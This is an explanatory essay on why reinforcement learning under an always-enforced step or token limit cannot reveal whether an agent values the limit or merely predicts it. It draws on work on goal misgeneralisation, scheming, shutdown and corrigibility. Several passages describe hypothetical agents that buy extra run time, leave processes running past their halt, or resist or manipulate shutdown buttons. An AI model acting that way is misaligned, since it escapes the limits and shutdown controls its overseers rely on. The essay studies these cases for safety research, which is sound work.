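# Valuing a limit or only predicting it: why training under an always-enforced limit cannot tell the two apart

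## How an enforced limit enters the training of an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot body, or a folder of files. Developers use this method to turn large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, into agents that write code and work through long tasks with tools. During training, the agent usually gets a limited number of steps or tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), and then the environment stops it, even if it hasn't finished. An enforced limit is a deadline or budget at which the environment halts the agent in every training episode, whatever the agent does.

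An agent whose goal extends only as far as an enforced limit can do well under that limit. An agent whose goal has no limit can do just as well if it correctly predicts when it will be halted. The two kinds of agent may behave differently once someone changes the limit, so AI safety researchers want to know which kind a given training run produces.

### The training loop

Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training as a loop. The agent receives an observation and selects an action according to its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. For a language-model agent, the policy is the network itself, and an action is a stretch of text, often containing a command for the environment to run. An episode is one run of a task. When it ends, the environment resets and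 another episode begins.

Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Murphy reads the factor either as extra weight on early rewards or as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, and the arithmetic is the same on both readings. When the length of an episode is fixed and known, designers can remove the discount by setting γ to 1.

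Reward changes the policy through a gradient update, a small adjustment of the network's weights in the direction that makes well-scored actions more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives a concrete recipe. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program scores each one for correctness and format. The training code then works out how far each score $r_i$ lies above or below the average of its group, measured in standard deviations. This is the answer's advantage:

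$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The update makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the text of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A small penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. No term in the formula represents what the network was aiming at when it produced the text.

A value function gives the expected return from following a policy from a given situation onward. Many algorithms learn an estimate of it and evaluate actions by whether they turn out better than the estimate; DeepSeek-AI's recipe uses the group average instead. A world model predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model of the environment as an optional element. "Model-based" algorithms learn such a model and use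 it, while "model-free" algorithms learn a good policy directly by trial and error.

A trained network may contain a world model even if its designer did not include one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) starts from PlaNet, an agent with one learned component that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward, so its forecast and its goal are in separate, labelled parts. A single network without such parts could still learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights. The paper cites a car-racing experiment in which model-free training produced, as a by-product, a predictor of the consequences of actions. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far present systems plan in this way. If a language-model agent does have a goal and a forecast, nobody can simply look up which of the two contains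 the deadline.

### What happens at the halt

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the usual set-up for language-model agents. An episode ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches the turn limit, and tests on the state of the environment then assign a reward of 1 or 0. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) allows 30 model calls per episode in a small simulated world of written instructions and counts anything unfinished by then as a failure. The limit was set at 30 to keep costs down, since further calls no longer improved the success rate by a meaningful amount. DeepSeek-AI let its model write up to 32,768 tokens per answer for the first 8,200 training steps and 65,536 after that.

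The halt affects learning first through the return, the sum of rewards, which stops at the last permitted step. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) work out how this affects an algorithm that learns a value function. After an ordinary step, the algorithm corrects its estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation. At a halt, if the limit is part of the task, the algorithm drops the second term and counts no future reward. If the limit is only there to reset the simulation often, so that the agent sees more varied situations, the designer can keep the second term and let the algorithm estimate what would have followed.

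The choice affects how the agent behaves. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward in episodes of 300 steps, treating the limit as part of the task and letting the robot observe the remaining time. It learned to throw itself forward in the last moments, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. A version that kept the second term, and trained in episodes of only 200 steps, hopped for at least a million steps.

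The agent also needs information about the limit to plan around it. Pardo and colleagues show this with a two-state puzzle. In the first state, the agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump to the second and earn one point. After jumping, it loses a point at every further step, so the best plan is to jump at the very last step. An agent that can't tell how much time has passed can't carry out that plan, because the last step looks like every other. The best it can do is never jump. If the limit never varies, a count of the steps so far gives the agent enough information. Designers of language-model agents can include the remaining budget in the text the agent reads at each turn.

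### Halting and charging

Instead of stopping an agent at its limit, training can let it run over and penalize the excess. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven training objectives for agents with budgets of tokens, tool calls or steps. Only one, Trunc, ends the run at the budget, and the agent keeps credit for any success it had achieved by then. Most of the others penalize the overrun. Gate gives no reward for a run that exceeds the budget, even a successful one, Gate-Neg subtracts a point, and Linear-Mag lowers the reward in proportion to the excess. Agents trained with Gate-Neg's fixed penalty were generally the best at staying within budget on their own.

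A training run can use both a cutoff and a penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, cuts answers off at 20,480 tokens. It also applies a penalty that grows evenly from zero at 16,384 tokens to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The team had also tried a variant that still cut answers off but left those answers out of the update, so they changed nothing in the network. With that variant, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 30 to 36.

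When exceeding the budget only incurs a penalty, training episodes can run past it, and the update depends on what the agent does there. An agent that values work beyond the budget will do some of that work in training and lose reward for it. When a halt enforces the limit, no episode contains a step beyond it, so no such step is ever rewarded or penalized. A penalty may leave other doubts about why an agent stays within the budget, but the doubt about whether it values the limit or only predicts it comes from halts.

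### Ten steps and a tool

Suppose an agent processes files. Each file takes one step and earns one point, and the environment halts the agent after step 10. At any time, the agent can instead start building a tool. Building takes six steps, during which the agent earns nothing, and afterward it processes two files per step. The agent can see the step count, rewards are not discounted, and there are always more files to process.

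An agent that builds the tool at once has four steps left to use it and earns 4 × 2 = 8 points, while one that never builds it earns 10. Starting later is worse, since an agent that processes two files before building earns 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. With n steps left, building earns 2(n − 6) points and plain work earns n, so building earns more only if more than 12 steps remain, which never happens in a ten-step episode. In a run of 100 steps, building at the start earns 188 points and plain work earns 100.

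Suppose training begins with an agent that gives the limit no weight and does not expect it. This agent builds the tool, because on an endless run the tool soon makes up for the score lost in building it. If it builds in 8 of 16 sampled episodes, the average score is 9 and the standard deviation is 1, so episodes with the tool have an advantage of −1 and those without it have +1. The update therefore makes building rarer. When only one episode in 16 includes the tool, that episode's advantage is about −3.9. Once none do, all 16 score 10, every advantage is zero, and the reward no longer changes the network.

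The example assumes that the reset wipes out the tool, so nothing carries over from one episode to the next. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith warns that what designers call an episode may differ from the "incentivized episode", the stretch of time over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. If tools survived the reset, building one could raise scores in later episodes, and some training methods might then favour doing so. With a clean reset, both kinds of episode cover the same ten steps.

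Training has thus taught the agent to respect the limit, but at least two different agents fit that description. A goal-limited agent values only the files processed by step 10, so it has no reason to use a tool that helps only later. A forecast-limited agent values every file it will ever process, but its world model predicts the halt, so it expects to process fewer files if it uses the tool. Both process ten files and score 10. Carlsmith describes a similar pair, a model that seeks the most gold coins within ten minutes and one that seeks the most gold coins over all time, and points out that both could earn the same reward in training that gives the reward after ten minutes. Since the score does not determine which agent forms, the remaining questions are what does, and whether an observer could later tell which one formed.

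### When the limit changes

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The agent keeps its skills and the feedback it received was correct, so neither incompetence nor a badly written reward explains the failure.

The definition follows *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which includes an experiment on the effect of episode length. An agent in a grid world collects apples for points, loses points when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. In the longer run it often destroyed all the monsters but kept gathering shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained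 on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake, because they had met situations without monsters. The experiment concerns situations missing from training and doesn't involve the agent's attitude to the limit itself, but the same mechanism applies to an enforced limit. Two settings of a network's weights can perform equally well in training and differ afterwards. Shah and colleagues attribute which one training produces to chance and to inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning process settle on one solution among several that fit the data.

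Which of the two file-processing agents has misgeneralised depends on why the designers set the limit. If they set it at ten steps to save computing time, and want as many files as possible processed in real use, the goal-limited agent has misgeneralised, because it has no reason to build the tool even in a run of 100 steps. If they wanted an agent that never works towards anything beyond its allotted steps, the forecast-limited agent has misgeneralised, and its perfect training score hid this.

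Changing a limit can reduce or reverse the gains from training for reasons unrelated to an agent's goals. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested language-model agents under different caps on the number of turns. The agents did much better than the same models before reinforcement learning when the caps were generous, but this advantage shrank under tight caps and reversed on some tasks. Training had mostly improved recovery from mistakes, which takes turns. In a grid-navigation task, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of situations just after an error, but in only 42.8% of situations overall. Because results like these concern skill, they could come from an agent that values the limit or from one that only predicts it.

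An agent's goal matters more as the agent becomes able to affect its own circumstances. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy whose goal is to fetch coffee. Staying in operation is useful to it only until it has fetched the coffee, whereas a policy with a long-term goal has a use for survival and resources for much longer. In the file example, the halt comes whatever the agent does, so training could never have rewarded an attempt to prevent it. But a forecast-limited agent that later found a way to keep running past step 10 would have a reason to use it, because every further file counts towards its goal.

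## What it means to value a limit and what it means to predict one

An agent that plans combines what it predicts with what it values. For each possible action a, it considers the histories h that might follow, including events after its own halt, and weighs the value of each history by its probability:

$$EV(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$$

The probabilities P come from the agent's world model, and the values U come from its goal. The agent takes the action with the highest total of P × U. A deadline can shorten the agent's plans by changing either P or U.

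### Three kinds of agent

A goal-limited agent has the limit in U, so U gives the same value to any two histories that match up to the limit, whatever follows. In the file example, U(h) is the number of files finished by step 10. The agent's world model may include the halt or leave it out, since nothing after step 10 affects U.

A forecast-limited agent has the limit only in its world model, P. U(h) counts every file no matter when it is finished, but P assigns a probability of almost 1 to a halt after step 10.

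A habitual agent has the limit in neither its values nor its predictions. Training has made certain actions likely in certain situations, so it processes an unprocessed file when it sees one. It doesn't build the tool because past updates made building it unlikely, and it has no representation of the reason. Carlsmith thinks a model could perform well for much of its training with a mix of local rules and impulses like these, and only later start pursuing an explicit goal. The same network could then be habitual early in training and forecast-limited at the end.

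For an agent that plans, let G be the last step whose outcomes count in its goal, and F the last step at which it expects to have any influence. It plans as far as the smaller of the two, min(G, F). A goal-limited agent has G = 10 and an F of at least 10, while a forecast-limited agent has F = 10 and no finite G, so both plan ten steps ahead.

G need not be a fixed number. An agent might care about the files it finishes within whatever budget it has, so G becomes 20 when the designers allow 20 steps. This agent never wants anything beyond its budget, but in a 20-step run it builds the tool, as a forecast-limited agent would. The unit of G also matters. Carlsmith points out that a model may learn its budget in units of its own, such as 100 clicks or keystrokes, and that nobody can say in advance how much calendar time this will cover once the model acts in the wider world. An agent that cares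 about everything up to its hundredth click could delay that click for a week while a slow process finishes.

### Five minutes for a maths problem

Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. Solving the problem is a natural goal for it to learn, and after the five minutes are up, the model may still care whether anyone solves it.

He compares this model with people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their influence. Suppose Anna and Ben both value a restaurant meal next year at 90% of the same meal today. Anna cares less about next year, so a guarantee that the meal will happen changes nothing for her. Ben cares equally about both years but sees a one-in-ten chance that the restaurant will have closed, so a guarantee would raise his valuation to 100%. The forecast-limited model is like Ben. It spends its five minutes on the problem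 because it expects to have no influence afterwards, and it would change its plans if it learned that it would have some.

A model like this could also do badly in training. In Carlsmith's example, the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it judges that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. Training would penalize the letter because the problem is still unsolved when time runs out. A forecast-limited model gets full marks only if it sees no better way to serve its goal than doing the task at once.

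A goal can also end within the episode without any reference to time. Carlsmith mentions a model that cares whether its response to a user is honest. Once the model has written the response, nothing that happens later can make it more or less honest, so this goal gives the model no reason to care about the consequences. That is why the definition of a goal-limited agent is based on what the value depends on and doesn't require the goal to mention time. In the file-processing example, such an agent would care only about spending the current step on a file. It would never build the tool, however long the run, and it would keep working past step 10.

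### Indifference and the wish to have stopped

The phrase "values the limit" covers two different attitudes. A goal-limited agent is indifferent to everything after step 10. Another agent might want to have stopped by then, so that a history in which it is still working at step 11 is worth less to it. Writing N for the number of files finished by step 10 and A for the number of steps the agent works after that, the two goals are:

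$$U_{\text{indifferent}} = N \qquad\qquad U_{\text{stop-seeking}} = N - cA, \quad c > 0$$

The stop-seeking agent gives weight to its own activity after the limit, so it does not meet the definition of a goal-limited agent. In training the halt keeps A at zero, and both agents score 10. If the halt fails to come, the stop-seeking agent stops, while the indifferent agent has no reason to stop or to continue. If the stop-seeking agent couldn't stop by itself, then with c = 0.5 and ten surplus steps ahead, it would give up four files to ensure a halt.

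*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes agents whose only final goal is their own shutdown. People would put obstacles between the agent and its off switch, and remove them in return for useful work. Wanting to stop can be very different from being indifferent to it. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown, for instance, might first set up defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent that gets too little utility from shutdown will give up some utility to keep people from pressing its shutdown button, while one that gets too much will do the same to get them to press it, and might cause harm on purpose to bring that about.

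Indifference depends on the agent knowing the time. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an agent with a dated goal, such as making a thousand paperclips before 2024, has little reason to keep hedging against failure once the date has passed, unless it is unsure of the date. A goal-limited agent that suspects its step counter is running fast has a reason to process an eleventh file.

Researchers also use "indifference" for an agent that doesn't care whether a particular event happens, which is a different property. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives and adjusts its values so that it gains nothing by preventing the detonation. The adjustment corrects the value of every world in which the event occurs, so that on average these worlds are worth as much as the matching worlds in which it doesn't.

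For example, a halt might come at step 10 of a run that would otherwise last 100 steps. If the agent builds the tool, it finishes 8 files with the halt and 188 without, so the correction adds 180 to the halted run. If it does plain work, it finishes 10 and 100, so the correction adds 90. The agent therefore compares 188 with 100, however likely the halt is, and builds the tool. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that, before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, such an agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will. In ten-step training it would score 8, and the updates would push against that choice. If the agent became certain of the halt, the correction would fail because, as Armstrong notes, the calculation would divide zero by zero. A goal-limited agent avoids these problems because it is indifferent to what happens after step 10 and can still plan for a ten-step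 run.

### Two mixed cases

An agent can have the limit in both its goal and its forecast. If G and F are both 10, correcting the forecast doesn't change its choices. An agent with G = 30 and F = 10 plans ten steps ahead in training, like the others. If it is told that the run will last 20 steps, it builds the tool, as a forecast-limited agent would. But it still cares about nothing after step 30, even if it is told that the run will last 1,000 steps.

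The other mixed case is an agent that has no limit in its goal and thinks it could continue past step 10, but expects a bad outcome if it does. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an agent that takes a shutdown request as evidence that continuing risks a catastrophe. It then prefers to stop, although stopping has no value under its goal. A trained agent could interpret a budget the same way, perhaps inferring that someone else needs the machine.

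Such an agent complies less reliably the more it could gain by overrunning. Suppose it expects an overrun to do harm worth b files. If it could run for 20 steps, building the tool and overrunning would be worth 28 − b, while stopping on time would be worth 10, so it complies if b is more than 18. If it could run for 100 steps, b would have to be more than 178.

Thorstad distinguishes this from a preference that depends on a request. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it than not, but once told to drop it, he prefers to drop it. That preference is part of the dog's goals and doesn't depend on predicting harm. It lasts only as long as the order stands, whereas a goal-limited agent doesn't care about step 11 whether or not anyone has asked it to stop.

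### Four changes to the file example

Four changes to the ten-step run, all made after training, show how these agents differ. In the first, the designers announce a run of 20 steps and the agent believes them. In the second, the run also lasts 20 steps, but the agent still expects a halt after step 10, because nobody told it about the change or because it doubts what it heard. In the third, the limit stays at 10 unless the agent uses its first step to make a request that extends the run to 20. In the fourth, the limit stays at 10, but the agent can use one step to start another process, which will handle 100 files after the halt. The table gives each agent's response, with G fixed at step 10 wherever the goal contains the limit.

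| Agent | Extension it believes in | Extension it doesn't believe in | One step buys ten more | One step starts a process that outlasts the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-limited | No tool; no preference after step 10 | No tool; no preference after step 10 | Declines | Declines |
| Stop-seeking | No tool; stops at step 10 | No tool; stops at step 10 | Declines | Declines |
| Forecast-limited | Builds the tool | No tool; keeps working if the halt fails to come | Accepts | Accepts, if files finished by others count |
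| Habitual | No tool; then whatever its routine produces | The same | No trained response | No trained response |
| Limit of 10 in both goal and forecast | As goal-limited | As goal-limited | Declines | Declines |
| Expects harm from overrunning | Builds the tool, if it takes the announcement to remove the harm | No tool; stops at step 10 | Accepts, if the extension removes the harm | Accepts, unless it expects harm from the process too |

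**An extension the agent believes in.** With 20 steps, the forecast-limited agent spends 6 building the tool and then processes 2 files per step for the other 14, finishing 28 files instead of the 20 it would finish without the tool. The goal-limited agent still counts only the files finished by step 10, so it doesn't build the tool. After step 10 it has no preference, but it may keep processing files out of routine and reach 20. A habitual agent may also finish 20, so you can't distinguish these two agents by file count alone.

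The extension also has to be large enough and come early enough. Building the tool is worthwhile only when more than 12 steps remain, so even the forecast-limited agent would gain nothing from building it if the new limit were 12, or if the limit were raised to 20 but the agent learned this only after step 8.

A forecast-limited agent plans for the run length it expects, so changing the real limit doesn't affect its plans until it notices the change. Suppose it assigns probability p to a 20-step run and 1 − p to a 10-step run. It expects to process 28p + 8(1 − p) files if it builds at the start, and 20p + 10(1 − p) if it does only plain work. Building gives the higher expected total only if p is above 0.2. Extending the limit without telling the agent leaves p near zero, so it processes ten files in ten steps, as the goal-limited agent does.

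At step 11, the agent that only predicted the limit gets its first evidence that the forecast was wrong, so it then has a reason to continue. The goal-limited agent has no such reason, but if it keeps working out of routine, an observer sees the same behaviour from both. The agent that expects harm from overrunning is easier to pick out because it stops on its own. Researchers who raise the token limit of a trained language model face the same complication, since the result may depend on what the model believes about the new limit.

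**More time in exchange for a step.** If the forecast-limited agent spends one step on the request, it has 19 left and can finish 2 × (19 − 6) = 26 files, against 10 without the extension. The goal-limited agent would lose one of the ten files it cares about and gain nothing. The offer is informative only because the request uses up a step. A goal-limited agent has no reason to turn down free time, though a stop-seeking agent would turn down even that. With an extension to 100 steps, the forecast-limited agent could finish 186 files, so it would give up more to get it. Elliott Thornley (2024) proves a related result in *The Shutdown Problem*, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence its shutdown button.

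Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, built such offers into small grid worlds where agents collect coins. In one, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing a "shutdown-delay button" gives it a third move, which lets it reach a coin worth 4. The team rewarded agents for varying the length of their runs while still collecting the best coins possible at each length. An ideal agent would press the button half the time. A language model trained on text versions of the task came close, scoring 0.96 out of 1 for neutrality.

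Unlike a goal-limited agent, this neutral agent cares about the coins in a longer run if it gets one. In the file example, it would build the tool after a believable announcement of 20 steps, but it would buy the extension only half the time. Thorstad objects that this wastes a lot of value. Here the neutral agent would finish 18 files on average, compared with 26 for the forecast-limited agent, and the gap would grow without bound as the extension got longer.

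By starting the other process, which keeps working after the halt, the forecast-limited agent gives up one file, gains 100 and ends with 109. This assumes that it wants the files finished, whoever does the work. Carlsmith notes that a model might care that "I" solve the maths problem, rather than that someone does. An agent that counts only its own files has no reason to start the other process, though it would still give up some work to get more time.

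The goal-limited agent declines because starting the process leaves it with one fewer file. But suppose the process also adds one file per step before the halt, beginning as soon as it starts. Starting it in the first step then gives 9 × 2 = 18 files by step 10, so the goal-limited agent starts it. Programming the process to shut down at step 10 would take another step and reduce the total to 16, so the agent leaves that out and the process keeps running after step 10.

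Soares and colleagues found the same gap in agents that are indifferent to their shutdown button. If such an agent wrote the software for heavy construction machinery, it would not give up anything, however small, to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. A stop-seeking agent might, but only if its wish to have stopped extends to the processes it leaves behind.

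## Why equal reward leaves the choice open

A goal-limited agent and a forecast-limited agent can earn exactly the same reward in training, however long training lasts. This follows from how episodes are scored, with no assumption about how either agent works internally.

### From the same behaviour to the same reward

The training code scores an episode on the actions the agent took and their results. It doesn't score the agent's reasons or anything that would have happened after the halt. If two language models write out different reasoning but issue the same commands, and the tests check only the finished files, both get the same score.

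The probability of a particular ten-step episode h is a product:

$$P(h) = \mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{10} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;\tau(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here μ is the probability of the starting situation, π gives the agent's action probabilities, and τ gives the environment's probabilities for what happens next. A situation includes all the information available to the agent, which for a language model is the whole text so far. Only π depends on the agent. If two agents have the same action probabilities in every reachable situation, every factor in the product is the same, so they produce each possible episode with the same probability. Expected reward is the average score over episodes, weighted by these probabilities, so it is also the same. Their actual scores in any one batch may differ by chance, but neither agent is more likely to score higher.

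Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write expected return as a sum over transitions, where a transition is a situation, an action and the situation that follows. They multiply each transition's reward by a count of how often the policy passes through it, with later passes discounted. A transition that never occurs, such as one the halt prevents, has a count of zero, so its reward does not affect expected return, whether it is 1 or a million.

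The two agents in the file example meet the condition. Both judge an action by how many files it will yield by step 10. Their estimates match, so if both use the same rule to turn estimates into action probabilities, they get the same probabilities, even if the rule sometimes selects an inferior action.

The two agents also act the same way in situations that neither would choose to enter. Suppose random exploration makes an agent spend its first four steps building the tool. Finishing the tool would take two more steps and leave four to use it, which would yield 8 files. Giving up would yield only 6, so both agents finish the tool.

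After two steps of building the tool, finishing it and abandoning it both yield 8 files. The goal-limited agent has no preference, but a forecast-limited agent with the slightest doubt about the halt would finish the tool, because it would yield more files if the run continued. The two agents can therefore earn equal reward without behaving identically. The argument requires a fairly accurate forecast, because an agent that seriously underestimated the chance of a halt would build the tool from the start and lose points.

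### Equal reward, different updates

It is tempting to conclude that training treats the two agents identically, but the argument only shows that their expected rewards are equal. A gradient update depends on the score and also on the network's internal structure. In the simplest case, the change in the weights θ after a group of episodes is:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_i)$$

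The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and $A_i$ is the advantage of episode i, computed from the scores. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the agent's actions in episode $e_i$ more probable. This direction can differ between two networks that assign the same probabilities to every action, because they compute those probabilities differently.

In a toy network with two weights, let g be how much the agent values files finished after step 10, and f how strongly it expects to get that far. Suppose the probability of building the tool rises with the product g × f. A nearly forecast-limited agent might have g = 1 and f = 0.2, and a nearly goal-limited one g = 0.2 and f = 1. Both products are 0.2, so the two agents build the tool equally often and earn the same expected reward.

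When an episode with the tool scores badly, the update lowers the product of g and f. The gradient changes each weight in proportion to the other. With a step of 0.1, the nearly forecast-limited agent moves to g = 0.98 and f = 0.10, and the nearly goal-limited agent moves to g = 0.10 and f = 0.98. The product is now 0.098 in both, so they still behave alike, even though the bad score mainly corrected the forecast in the first agent and the goal in the second.

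Updates can also make two such agents behave differently. An agent with g = 0.5 and f = 0.4 starts from the same product of 0.2. The same step takes it to 0.46 and 0.35, for a product of 0.161, which leaves it more inclined to build than the other two.

The settings with g × f = 0.2 form a curve along which expected reward is constant. Moving along this curve doesn't change the probability of any action, so an update never pushes a network in that direction. It pushes the network off the curve, and where the network lands depends on where it started. Real networks are unlikely to store their goal and forecast as single numbers, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a set of weight changes leaves the policy the same in every reachable situation, the reward doesn't push the weights in that direction.

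People sometimes say that training gives "no signal" about whether an agent values a limit or predicts it. This is accurate only in the sense that both kinds of agent earn the same reward. The updates may still favour one kind because of the network and its history. Once every episode scores 10 and the updates stop, neither kind of agent changes further.

### Rewards on steps that never happen

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees how an agent behaves and tries to infer the reward function behind it. The observer runs into the same difficulty. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly how much about the reward function remains undetermined, even with unlimited data.

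A transition is possible if the environment can produce it from the given situation and action. It is reachable if it is part of a sequence of possible transitions that begins in a starting situation. Neither depends on what the agent tends to do. Building the tool at step 1 stays reachable even after training has made it extremely rare, because some behaviour would lead to it. Processing a file at step 11 is unreachable because no behaviour leads to it while the halt is in place.

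Masking a set of transitions means letting the reward on them vary freely while keeping it fixed everywhere else. When written as reward functions, the goals of the forecast-limited, goal-limited and stop-seeking agents differ only on unreachable transitions, so masking those transitions can turn any one of these goals into either of the others.

Theorem 3.4 covers an observer who watches an agent that tries every action sometimes and chooses better actions exponentially more often. With enough episodes, the observer learns the agent's action probabilities in every reachable situation but nothing about unreachable ones, so the reward on unreachable transitions could be anything. The observer also cannot detect two other kinds of change to the reward. One is potential shaping, which moves reward earlier or later in a way that cancels out over the whole run. The other redistributes the reward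 for an action among its possible results while keeping the average the same.

Theorem 3.9 is about judgements instead of behaviour. A person repeatedly says which of two whole episodes is better, making more mistakes when the two are close in value. The error rates therefore show how far apart the episodes are in value, which a plain ranking does not. But the comparisons still leave open the rewards on unreachable transitions and any potential shaping that shifts every episode's total by the same amount. If two reward functions give the same total to every episode that can occur, comparing those episodes cannot distinguish the two functions.

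By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.8 that comparing all possible fragments of episodes, including fragments that begin in situations no episode reaches, leaves only the rewards for impossible transitions undetermined. Someone could ask a person whether processing a file at step 11 is better than doing nothing, and the answer would distinguish the three reward functions above. Training under an enforced limit includes no such question, since every episode runs from the start to the halt.

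More recent work has found the same limits in other settings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that in tasks with a fixed number of steps, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping and any changes on events that have zero probability under the observed policy. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), richer data from the same environment can't remove the ambiguity caused by shaping.

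*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. This reward function fits any agent's behaviour perfectly. For the trained file-processing agent, it would assign a high reward to processing a file and a very low one to building the tool, without including deadlines or finished files. It describes a habit in the form of a goal, and it could predict behaviour badly once the environment changed.

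### Moving to a new environment

This freedom matters when someone uses a reward function outside the environment where an algorithm learned it. Skalse and colleagues observe that if the reachable situations in the two environments are very different, there can be no guarantee, and the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. Raising a limit from 10 steps to 100 is a change of this kind, because the training data contain nothing about situations in the added 90 steps.

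Their Theorem 4.2 shows that much smaller changes can cause problems too. Let $R_1$ be the true reward, τ₁ the way the training environment responds to actions, and τ₂ the way the new environment responds. For any choice of numbers, one for each situation and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ, some reward function $R_2$ has the same average as $R_1$ for every action under τ₁ but has the chosen numbers as its averages under τ₂.

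Suppose that after a certain action the training environment halts the agent with probability 0.9 and lets it continue with probability 0.1, while in the new environment the two results are equally likely. The true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 2 for being halted and −8 for continuing also averages 1 in training, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1, but it averages −3 in the new environment. The proof likewise uses two equations, one for each environment, which always have a solution when the probabilities differ.

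Even a tiny difference is enough, but the rewards then have to be more extreme. If the chance of a halt falls only from 0.9 to 0.89, rewards of 41 with a halt and −359 without one average 1 before the change and −3 after it.

In a more visual example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for all three results. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, the two functions are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

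They also prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor, using potential shaping. Suppose an agent can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate stop, and we add 90 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtract 100 from the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later deduction counts for 90, so the two changes cancel. With a factor of 0.95, it counts for 95, so the changes make the detour worth 5 less. Larger additions and deductions could reverse any preference between the two routes.

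Theorem 4.2 requires rewards defined over successor states, so that the same action can earn different amounts depending on what follows it. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) gives an example in which such a reward averages zero for every action under one set of dynamics, making all actions equally good, but favours one action over another under different dynamics. This construction doesn't work if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, because the reward then can't vary with the result.

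Under this restriction, the rewards on unreachable transitions can still take any value. "At step 11, process a file" is already a situation and an action, and no training episode contains it. Its reward can be 0, 1 or −0.5, and doesn't have to depend on what comes next. The enforced-limit case therefore depends on masking, which requires neither successor-state rewards nor unusual values like 41 and −359.

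Skalse and Abate show that no fixed inductive bias can always pick the true reward function from those that fit the data, because the same data leads to the same choice whichever reward is true. If one team wants an agent that cares only about its ten steps, and another wants as many files processed as possible, the same algorithm trained on identical ten-step episodes can't learn the right goal for both.

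An assumption about the true reward can help if it is correct and built into the algorithm. Skalse and Abate give the example of a true reward that is probably simple and an algorithm biased toward simple rewards. The learned reward is then likely to be close to the true one, provided the simple rewards that fit the data are all close to each other. It isn't obvious that this condition holds in the file example, because "every file" and "every file by step 10" are both fairly simple.

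### From inferring rewards to training agents

All these theorems are about inferring a reward from known behaviour. In training, developers already know the reward but don't know what goal the network will acquire, so only some of the results apply.

Changing a reward function's value on an unreachable transition changes no episode's total. The same is true of an agent's own goal, which assigns values to events much as a reward function does. If two agents' goals differ only on events after the halt, and both agents know about the halt, they have the same reasons for every choice in training. The training reward then can't favour either goal.

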